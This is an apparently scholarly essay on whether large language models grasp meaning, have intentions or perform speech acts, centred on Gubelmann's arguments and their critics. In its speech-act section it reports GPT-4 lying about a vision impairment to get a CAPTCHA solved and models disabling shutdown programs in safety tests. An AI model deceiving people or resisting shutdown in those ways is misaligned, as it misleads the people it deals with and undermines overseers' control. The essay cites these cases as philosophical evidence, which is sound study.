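The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves things outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text receives only form, so it cannot learn meaning.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, A and B live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works until a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. They claim that the octopus would now give itself away, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

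Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D. C, a survival expert on an island with hundreds of angry bears, keeps them off with sticks and constantly tells D how. An octopus that had also overheard these two could give A excellent advice. The octopus would need more text, on another subject, but no new kind of input. In the conference paper *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), Gubelmann adds a point from Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson that very few people could help A either, and nobody concludes that the rest of us don't understand English.

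The extension counts against Bender and Koller's prediction. If the octopus fails, the reason may be that it has heard nothing about bears. Gubelmann goes further, saying that for any counterexample they offer, he could name a body of text that would enable the octopus to pass. This is plausible where someone has already described the solution. If A's problem is new, the octopus has to work out an answer from what it has overheard about other things, and the story of C and D doesn't show that it could. How LLMs have since performed is better evidence on this point.

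We also learn little about understanding from the extension, because a sceptic would still see only more form even if C and D talked about bears for years. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. The octopus's messages still intuitively seem to have only the meaning that the islanders read into them, and none of their own.

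### Is there a symbol grounding problem?

This remaining worry is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. He asked how symbols can mean anything if they are connected only to other symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one word after another without finding out what any of them means.

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann argues that LLMs do not have the symbol grounding problem. He distinguishes this philosophical problem from engineering problems of the same name, such as getting a system to link what a camera records to the right words. An engineering problem remains until the system can do the task, however theorists think about it, whereas the philosophical problem would disappear if they stopped thinking about the matter in a certain way. He takes Bender and Koller's worry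 to be philosophical because the octopus in their thought experiment can give good advice without any grounding.

He then traces that way of thinking to the computational theory of mind, according to which the mind is a kind of computer. In the version that Jerry Fodor made influential, people think by processing symbols in an unconscious "language of thought", also called Mentalese. Harnad was writing about this theory, and Gubelmann agrees that it has a grounding problem. Nobody is aware of the symbols of Mentalese or uses them in conversation, so it is unclear what could give them meaning.

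A similar question arises in formal semantics, where linguists interpret sentences using abstract models. If "Px" stands for "x is a stick", the model assigns P a set of individuals in an abstract domain. One can ask what connects this set to real sticks. Gubelmann answers that such models analyse statements that already have meaning, so the models don't have to supply it.

What Gubelmann calls correspondence theories hold that words get their meaning by being mapped onto things, so anyone without the mapping doesn't have the meaning. Pragmatic theories like Brandom's hold that meaning comes from a community's norms. English speakers can use "this is a dog" to make a claim because they have norms for using it, whereas they have none for "tkr br drkg". These norms leave patterns in what people write. A language model can infer the norms from the patterns, and pragmatic theories require no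 further link between the word "dog" and dogs.

Gubelmann thinks that the evidence favours the pragmatic theory. A correspondence theory predicts that some linguistic tasks will remain beyond models trained on text, while the pragmatic theory predicts no such limit. LLMs have kept mastering tasks that people thought were beyond them, which counts against Bender and Koller's version of the correspondence theory. But a correspondence theorist who thinks that text carries enough information about the world could have predicted the same success. Many newer models were also trained on images, so their performance is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

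The last step of the argument concerns the inside of the models. A neural network is not built to manipulate symbols, so Gubelmann saw nothing in it that needed grounding unless there was reason to suppose that it had its own language of thought, or Mentalese. Fodor attributed one to humans because thought is productive, in that we can form endlessly many sentences ("Sarah is Mary's daughter", "Sarah is Mary's daughter's daughter"), and systematic, as when we chain one valid inference to another. Gubelmann knew of no good evidence that LLMs were productive in this sense, and thought that they were poor at systematic inference. He conceded that he would have to reconsider his argument if researchers found decisive reasons to attribute a language of thought to LLMs.

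### The case for grounded vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that vectors face a grounding problem and that LLMs can solve it. Gubelmann discusses the first version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which was published in April 2023. The final version appeared in February 2026. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, such as links between words and sensory representations, or between words and other words. They argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to what it is about, solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations.

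An internal state must meet two conditions to be grounded in this way. It must carry information about something in the world, and evolution or learning must have selected it because it carries that information. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they do. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. The selection condition makes this error possible, because a state that merely correlated with edges could not misrepresent them.

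LLMs can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later training in which human judges compare a model's answers. If judges prefer the more accurate answer, training strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right. But judges can only reward what they believe is accurate, so training may also favor persuasive falsehoods. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the position on the board, and these states affect which moves the models produce.

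This account conflicts with Gubelmann's inferentialism. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that inferences may exhaust the meaning of a word like "and", but not the meaning of a word for something in the world. Gubelmann replies that a pragmatist theory doesn't need words to connect to things in the world, and that anyone who treats vectors as symbols must say what this explains. His demand for an explanation is fair. But a neuron that detects edges is not a word in a language of thought, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory can apply to vectors even if LLMs have no such language. Internal content also helps to explain how the board-game models behave, because what a model represents about the board helps to explain its moves.

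The two sides partly answer different questions. The norms of English may determine what "dog" means in a chatbot's reply without determining whether anything inside the chatbot is about dogs. Gubelmann says that social norms could not give meaning to Mentalese, because nobody uses it in a norm-governed way. Nobody uses a model's vectors that way either, so if they have content, it must come from something other than social norms.

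Philosophers have not settled the matter since. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the vector grounding problem unsolved. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts five standard positions, which differ over whether models have inferential or referential semantics and whether training on feedback makes a difference.

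The case for a language of thought in LLMs is stronger than it was in 2024, though still indirect. AI systems now produce long mathematical proofs that require a great deal of systematic inference, which removes one of Gubelmann's reasons for claiming that nothing about LLMs calls for a language of thought to explain it. However, a network might produce these proofs without reasoning in sentence-like symbols. The board-game findings are evidence of internal representations, but a representation of a board need not have the grammar of a language, so the condition in Gubelmann's caveat has not been met. In a blog post on their final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of LLMs may be partly or wholly "alien" and not match human concepts. In a 2026 survey, Millière and a colleague still list compositionality and representation among the topics on which philosophers deeply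 disagree.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

In his Göttingen talk of May 2024, Gubelmann argued that LLMs do not understand meaning, even if they can learn the norms of a language from text and those norms fix what its words mean. According to his slides, there seems to be no limit in principle to how well LLMs can perform any linguistic task, but they act in accordance with rules without following them. They cannot decide to break a rule, for instance by lying. A footnote in the conference paper, published that November, states the general principle that a being follows a norm only if it can decide not to. A pocket calculator conforms to the rules of addition but doesn't follow them in this sense.

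The 2022 article is hard to reconcile with this. In it, Gubelmann discussed Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who continues a series of numbers. He wrote that we need not know what goes on inside the pupil, because continuing the series correctly "just is what it means to follow the rule in question". He also argued that models have a modest kind of autonomy, since they work out their own rules for doing a given task, but lack the Kantian kind, which is the ability to ask whether a task is worthwhile or morally permissible. He concluded that programs "cannot decide to disobey their makers" but could still come to understand language.

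Wittgenstein's pupil is human and could refuse to continue the series. This explains the remark about the pupil, but not the conclusion about programs, so it doesn't show that Gubelmann is consistent. The difference between disobeying one's maker and breaking a rule of language doesn't show this either, because a lie, unlike a mistake, is a falsehood told on purpose, and Gubelmann thinks that models have no purposes of their own.

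More likely, he changed his mind about how much understanding requires. In a footnote to the 2022 article, he acknowledged that most Wittgenstein scholars might disagree with him, because their idea of understanding includes a kind of normativity that in practice only humans can have. In 2024 he adopted such a requirement himself, drawing on Brandom. He did not insist on it in the conference paper, where he left open whether LLMs can understand meaning. But the principle in his footnote, combined with what he said in Göttingen, implies that they cannot.

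The change makes his position harder to test. On his 2022 view, better performance could have shown that a model understands, but on his 2024 view it could not, because even a model that conformed perfectly to every rule might be following none. Gubelmann had criticised Searle and others for adding requirements that make no difference to how we judge whether someone understands, and one could now make the same criticism of him. He could answer that the ability to break a rule does make a practical difference, since we blame a liar but only correct someone who is mistaken. He would then have to explain why a chatbot's false statement can never be a lie, and for that he relies on the claim that LLMs have no intentions.

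## Why language models do not perform speech acts

In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts Are Beyond Them (For Now)* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024), Gubelmann argues that LLMs have no intentions. He imagines a tortoise on a beach whose tracks happen to spell out the solution to a passer-by's existential problem. The tortoise has not told the passer-by anything, because it did not intend to help. ChatGPT is much more likely than a tortoise to give good advice, but Gubelmann thinks it would be just as wrong to say that ChatGPT was talking to the person who asked.

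### The argument

J.L. Austin introduced the idea of a speech act to mainstream English-speaking philosophy, and John Searle made it more systematic. Gubelmann mostly follows Searle, for whom the basic unit of communication is the act of producing a word or sentence rather than the word or sentence itself. Someone who says "the ice is thin" may be warning a skater or reporting a measurement, and the sentence alone doesn't determine which.

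If speaking is a kind of acting, it must meet the conditions for acting. Gubelmann draws on Donald Davidson, who held that an action must be intentional under some description. A man who offends his mother-in-law with a joke meant to amuse her has still acted, because he meant to tell the joke. According to Gubelmann, most philosophers of action have since agreed that nobody can act without intending something. The intention need not be a conscious plan. In everyday conversation it often stays implicit, but speakers can make it explicit if necessary.

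Gubelmann sums up his argument in four lines, using "illocute" to mean "perform a speech act":

1. A speaker must be able to illocute.
2. To illocute, a being must have intentions.
3. LLMs have no intentions.
4. Therefore, LLMs are not speakers.

An intention here is a goal that someone pursues in acting, which differs from "intentionality", the property of being about something. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a model's internal states can be about things in the world, the model might still have no intentions.

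Gubelmann argues that even a very capable model would have no intentions. In his example, a racist in San Francisco wants a dish from a Chinese restaurant whose staff speak only Chinese. Her instructions to her AI assistant are full of grammatical mistakes and racial slurs. The assistant corrects the grammar, replaces the slurs with neutral words, translates the order and phones the restaurant. It handles nearly all the communication, but it isn't hungry and has no wish to protect the staff from abuse. Gubelmann concludes that it intends nothing and merely functions.

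He adds that the models have no intentions because they are mathematical functions. That reason alone is not enough, since one could equally say that brains have no intentions because they are electrochemical systems. Gubelmann therefore needs a way to tell which systems have intentions, and he offers one.

### Malfunction or deliberate error

His test is whether it makes sense to distinguish between a system malfunctioning and a system deliberately doing the wrong thing. The distinction makes sense for people. A police officer might misread the number plate of a speeding car, or read it correctly and record a different number on purpose.

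Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to hunt deer and gets advice so bad that they would never catch one. If ChatGPT had intentions, we could sensibly ask whether it had malfunctioned or had given bad advice to protect the deer. Gubelmann adds that the goal of protecting the deer would have to be ChatGPT's own, not just the result of a mechanism the developers had added to stop people from doing harm with the system.

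He uses this test against Green and Michel, who in 2022 imagined a police robot called RoboCop. Its neural network decides whether to fine a speeding driver or only issue a warning, and they argued that it performs a speech act when it announces the decision. Gubelmann replies that RoboCop only produces the sounds that its training makes most likely. It functions if its verdicts are accurate and malfunctions if they are wrong too often. Unlike a human officer, it cannot work perfectly and still decide to wrong the driver.

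Some behaviour of real LLMs is harder to classify. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses an early safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

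This case is not one of Gubelmann's examples, but one can apply his test to it. If the model had classified itself as a person with poor eyesight, its answer would have been an error. But its written reasoning contained the truth, and the false answer helped it complete its task. If that reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer, the distinction between malfunction and deliberate falsehood makes sense here.

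Gubelmann could still object that the goal was not the model's own, because the testers had set the task. But they had not told the model to hide what it was. People also lie to achieve goals that others have set, as when a press officer lies for an employer. Gubelmann says that a soldier who commits a crime under orders is less responsible for it, but he does not say that the soldier has done nothing. He could answer that the soldier has goals of her own and could refuse, but his verdict on LLMs would then depend on a theory of where goals come from, which the test alone cannot supply.

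Gubelmann says that LLMs do not care about their continued existence, so shutdown avoidance might be better evidence of a model's own goals, depending on why the model does it. In safety tests, some models have disabled the program that would switch them off. If a model does so only to finish its assigned task, survival is a means to someone else's end. Resistance with no task at stake would be stronger evidence. Gubelmann could reply that training had put the goal there, but evolution put the drive to survive into bacteria, and he counts that drive as their own. He therefore needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

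### Watches and organisms

Gubelmann finds the reason in Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, which contrasts mechanisms with organisms. He illustrates the contrast with an example from a 2022 paper he wrote with Marco Toscano, which gives a fuller Kantian analysis of language models. A watchmaker builds a watch that will show the time, date and phase of the moon for centuries, drawing its energy from the wearer's wrist. Unless the watch malfunctions, anyone who knows how it is built can calculate its exact state on 28 December 2199. The watchmaker decided both what the watch is for and how it works.

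A single-celled organism also consists of lifeless matter, but it organises this matter itself. It maintains a membrane between itself and its surroundings, obtains energy and repairs damage. Survival is an intrinsic goal for the organism in the sense that it would cease to be an organism if it stopped trying to survive. A model that stopped resisting shutdown would still be the same model. This gives Gubelmann an answer to the comparison with evolution, because for him a goal is intrinsic if it helps to make the being what it is, regardless of what first produced the goal.

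He distinguishes three kinds of autonomy, or self-direction. His examples fit them as follows:

| | Material: maintains its own body | Cognitive: finds its own means to a goal | Moral: sets and judges its own goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | no | no | no |
| Single-celled organism | yes | no | no |
| Crow | yes | yes | no |
| Human being | yes | yes | yes |
| LLM | no | yes | no |

A crow that drops a nut on the road intends to crack the shell, but not to cause a traffic jam when drivers stop to take pictures. Philosophers disagree about how complex a being must be before its behaviour counts as action. Tyler Burge finds agency even in single-celled organisms, while Davidson restricts it to rational beings. Gubelmann does not have to choose between them, because both treat agents as organisms.

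This agreement gives him less support than he suggests. Until recently, every plausible example of an agent was an organism, so philosophers could agree on the examples without having shown that only organisms can act. Gubelmann also cites philosophers of biology who hold that we cannot explain living things without referring to purposes. If they are right, organisms have goals, but it doesn't follow that only organisms can have them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein instead look for signs of beliefs, desires and intentions in models' internal representations and dispositions to act. They can do this without first deciding whether a model would have to be alive to have such states.

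### Why "for now"

The LLM's row in the table is why Gubelmann's title includes the words "for now". Kant thought that cognitive and moral autonomy went together, and that only an organism could have them. According to Gubelmann, LLMs have cognitive autonomy but lack moral autonomy and are not organisms. Their internal settings start out random, and during training different parts take on different functions without anyone assigning them. In the first transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, one layer apparently learned to work out what pronouns refer to after three and a half days of training, a problem engineers had struggled with for decades. He therefore calls LLMs "organismic mechanisms", a category Kant's division does not allow for.

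Gubelmann asks why moral autonomy could not also exist without a living body if cognitive autonomy can. A being with both but no material autonomy would be a mind that could move between computers more or less intact. The existence of such a being would come close to proving dualism, the view that minds can exist independently of bodies, which he regards as alien to Kant's thinking.

Gubelmann's concession that LLMs find their own means makes it harder to defend his premise that they have no intentions. In ordinary speech, to choose a means is to intend it, as the crow intends to crack the nut. He can reply that the crow's intention serves the crow's own goal, whereas everything a model does serves a goal that people gave it. This reply defends the premise if a being without a body to maintain can't have goals of its own. But he thinks LLMs have begun to break this kind of link between body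 and mind. His argument therefore gives better support to the claim that LLMs have not yet shown any goals of their own than to his stronger claim that mechanisms can never have intentions.

He may also have conceded too much. In principle, someone who knew a model's random starting values, its training data and every training step could calculate what it would learn, as with the watch. "Autonomous" would then mean only that no person chose or foresaw what the model learned. On that reading, LLMs do not threaten Kant's division, but Gubelmann also loses his reason for placing them partway between watches and living things.

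He does not expect artificial speakers even in the long run. If future models acquired goals of their own, they would have become non-biological organisms. They would then no longer be artificial in Kant's sense, so "artificial speaker" might be a contradiction in terms. He suggests that this development may take a long time, since evolution took so long to get from the first organisms to human beings, but he sees no reason to assume the same timescale.

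Gubelmann returned to the subject in September 2025 at a conference in Zurich that he organised with Peter Hongler, Ghassen Karray and Toscano. The occasion was a new book by Brandom and the philosopher Ulf Hlobil, *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*. According to the University of Zurich's *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, Gubelmann argued that taking part in norm-governed practices requires a "teleological double structure", the ability to set one's own goals and sometimes violate them. He argued that crediting software with this ability presupposes a dualism, and that even if one accepts dualism, the mental side seems unable to have goals.

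In 2024, Gubelmann treated dualism as a possibility that LLMs might revive. By 2025, dualism no longer seemed to offer software a way to become a speaker, although he still said only that software "might not" be able to take part. A possible reason, on his Kantian view, is that goals begin with an organism's need to keep itself alive, and a mind that could be copied between machines would have no such need.

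*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to Gubelmann the view that LLMs take part in some norm-governed practices because human feedback shapes them during training. This reading does not fit the talk or his article's claim that LLMs cannot act. It also suggests a disagreement where the two positions nearly agree, since the paper treats LLMs as tools that cannot literally lie, partly because they do not understand a reward in training as a reason.

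### Does speaking require intentions?

Gubelmann discusses a tradition that includes Martin Heidegger's claim that "language speaks", which taken literally means that no individual speaker is necessary. Gubelmann accepts a milder version, that our language shapes what we think and say, but sees no reason to conclude that speakers lack agency.

A more difficult objection is that listeners may not need a speaker with intentions to learn from a statement. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, points out that someone who believes chatbots make assertions can concede that LLMs have no intentions and call their statements "quasi-assertions". A traveller seems to learn the same thing in the same way from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. If so, showing that LLMs lack intentions may settle only whether the word "assertion" applies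 to their statements.

Almotahari nevertheless agrees that current LLMs cannot assert anything. In his view, paradigm cases of human assertion depend on cooperation. The speaker takes the listener's goals into account, which is a form of respect, and anyone who receives this respect owes it in return. We owe LLMs no such respect, he argues, so they cannot be showing it to us. His argument explains why a speaker's attitudes might matter to communication, which Gubelmann's does not, but it will not persuade anyone who is unsure what we owe to LLMs.

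Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, class Gubelmann's argument as a version of the "attitudes objection". They give an example similar to his tortoise, in which ants happen to spell out a sentence in the sand without saying anything. But they fault him and others for not explaining why chatbots seem to make assertions. Developers arguably train chatbots partly to provide information. Users treat a false answer as a "hallucination" but don't object to a false sentence in a story they have asked for. Chatbots also defend what they have said, give reasons for it and withdraw it when challenged.

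None of this is true of the tortoise, whose tracks help only by luck and which could not answer a follow-up question. Williams and Bayne therefore propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how the ability to assert develops. Gubelmann's four-line argument has no such category, although one would suit his view that LLMs fall between ordinary mechanisms and organisms.

Inferentialists can challenge Gubelmann from within his own framework. The premise that speech requires intentions comes from Searle and Davidson. Brandom instead explains assertion through commitments: whoever asserts something becomes answerable for it and must be ready to give reasons. An inferentialist might then ask whether a chatbot can do this, without asking about its intentions. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that any AI system able to play "the game of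 giving and asking for reasons" has a place in the space of reasons. At the Zurich conference, Ryan Simonelli argued that training on language alone is enough to master inferences, and that we should therefore credit LLMs with concepts even though they feel nothing. Gubelmann could accept Simonelli's conclusion, because having concepts is not the same as performing speech acts, but Marchettoni's is harder for him to accept. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues more generally that theories built around human speakers often seem ill-suited to LLMs.

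Bahareh Izadi argued at the same conference that LLMs cannot play the game, because a player must undertake commitments, have a standing in the community and recognise others as entitled to hold it to account. These conditions are social, so they don't obviously require a living body. Hlobil, whose grounds were closer to Gubelmann's, held that an AI system could follow norms in the full sense only if its own nature determined what was good for it. He relied partly on the idea that we cannot punish such systems.

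Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, as Williams and Bayne report, make a similar point about assertion. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to complain. It responds to criticism, but criticism is not bad for it, so it makes no assertions. They think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it. Organisms meet a related requirement in Gubelmann's account because they can fail to survive. But if caring about something is enough, a being might meet the requirement without maintaining a body. Gubelmann's conclusion about current LLMs would then not need the Kantian claim that only organisms can act.

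Others argue that LLMs do not perform speech acts because they lack certain abilities. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that LLMs cannot understand causal relations and therefore cannot understand other minds. On Paul Grice's account, an assertion requires an intention to produce a belief in someone else, so a being that does not understand beliefs could not make one. Progress in AI could undermine this argument more easily than Gubelmann's, because a model that understood causal relations would refute it. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, cites Gubelmann in passing and draws on Jürgen Habermas. He argues that chatbots are not communicative agents because they do not share a world with us in which they could make and defend claims to truth, rightness and sincerity.

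### Who is responsible for what a chatbot says?

Gubelmann presents his argument as support for the philosopher Elena Popa, who concludes that if AI systems are not autonomous actors, their creators are ultimately liable for any harm the systems cause. Green and Michel reach much the same conclusion, although they disagree with him about RoboCop. In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they say that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them, and that people or companies ultimately bear the responsibility.

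But even if a chatbot cannot be responsible for what it says, that does not settle who is. It might be the user, or nobody. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning. Löhr thinks Amazon would be responsible for racist remarks, a wrong delivery or a defective product, but not for every false statement or broken promise. He would rather extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that they do not speak.

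Löhr's example counts against the idea that the makers are the source of everything a chatbot says. It is weaker evidence against Popa's conclusion about harm, because a company can be liable for damage caused by its product without having made the product's statements or promises. Even then, there may be no one who owes the owner the truth about the oven.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that this affects what users are justified in believing. In their view, a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A patient who gets medical advice from a chatbot would then need to know whether a doctor or a company accepts responsibility for it, however reliable the chatbot has been.
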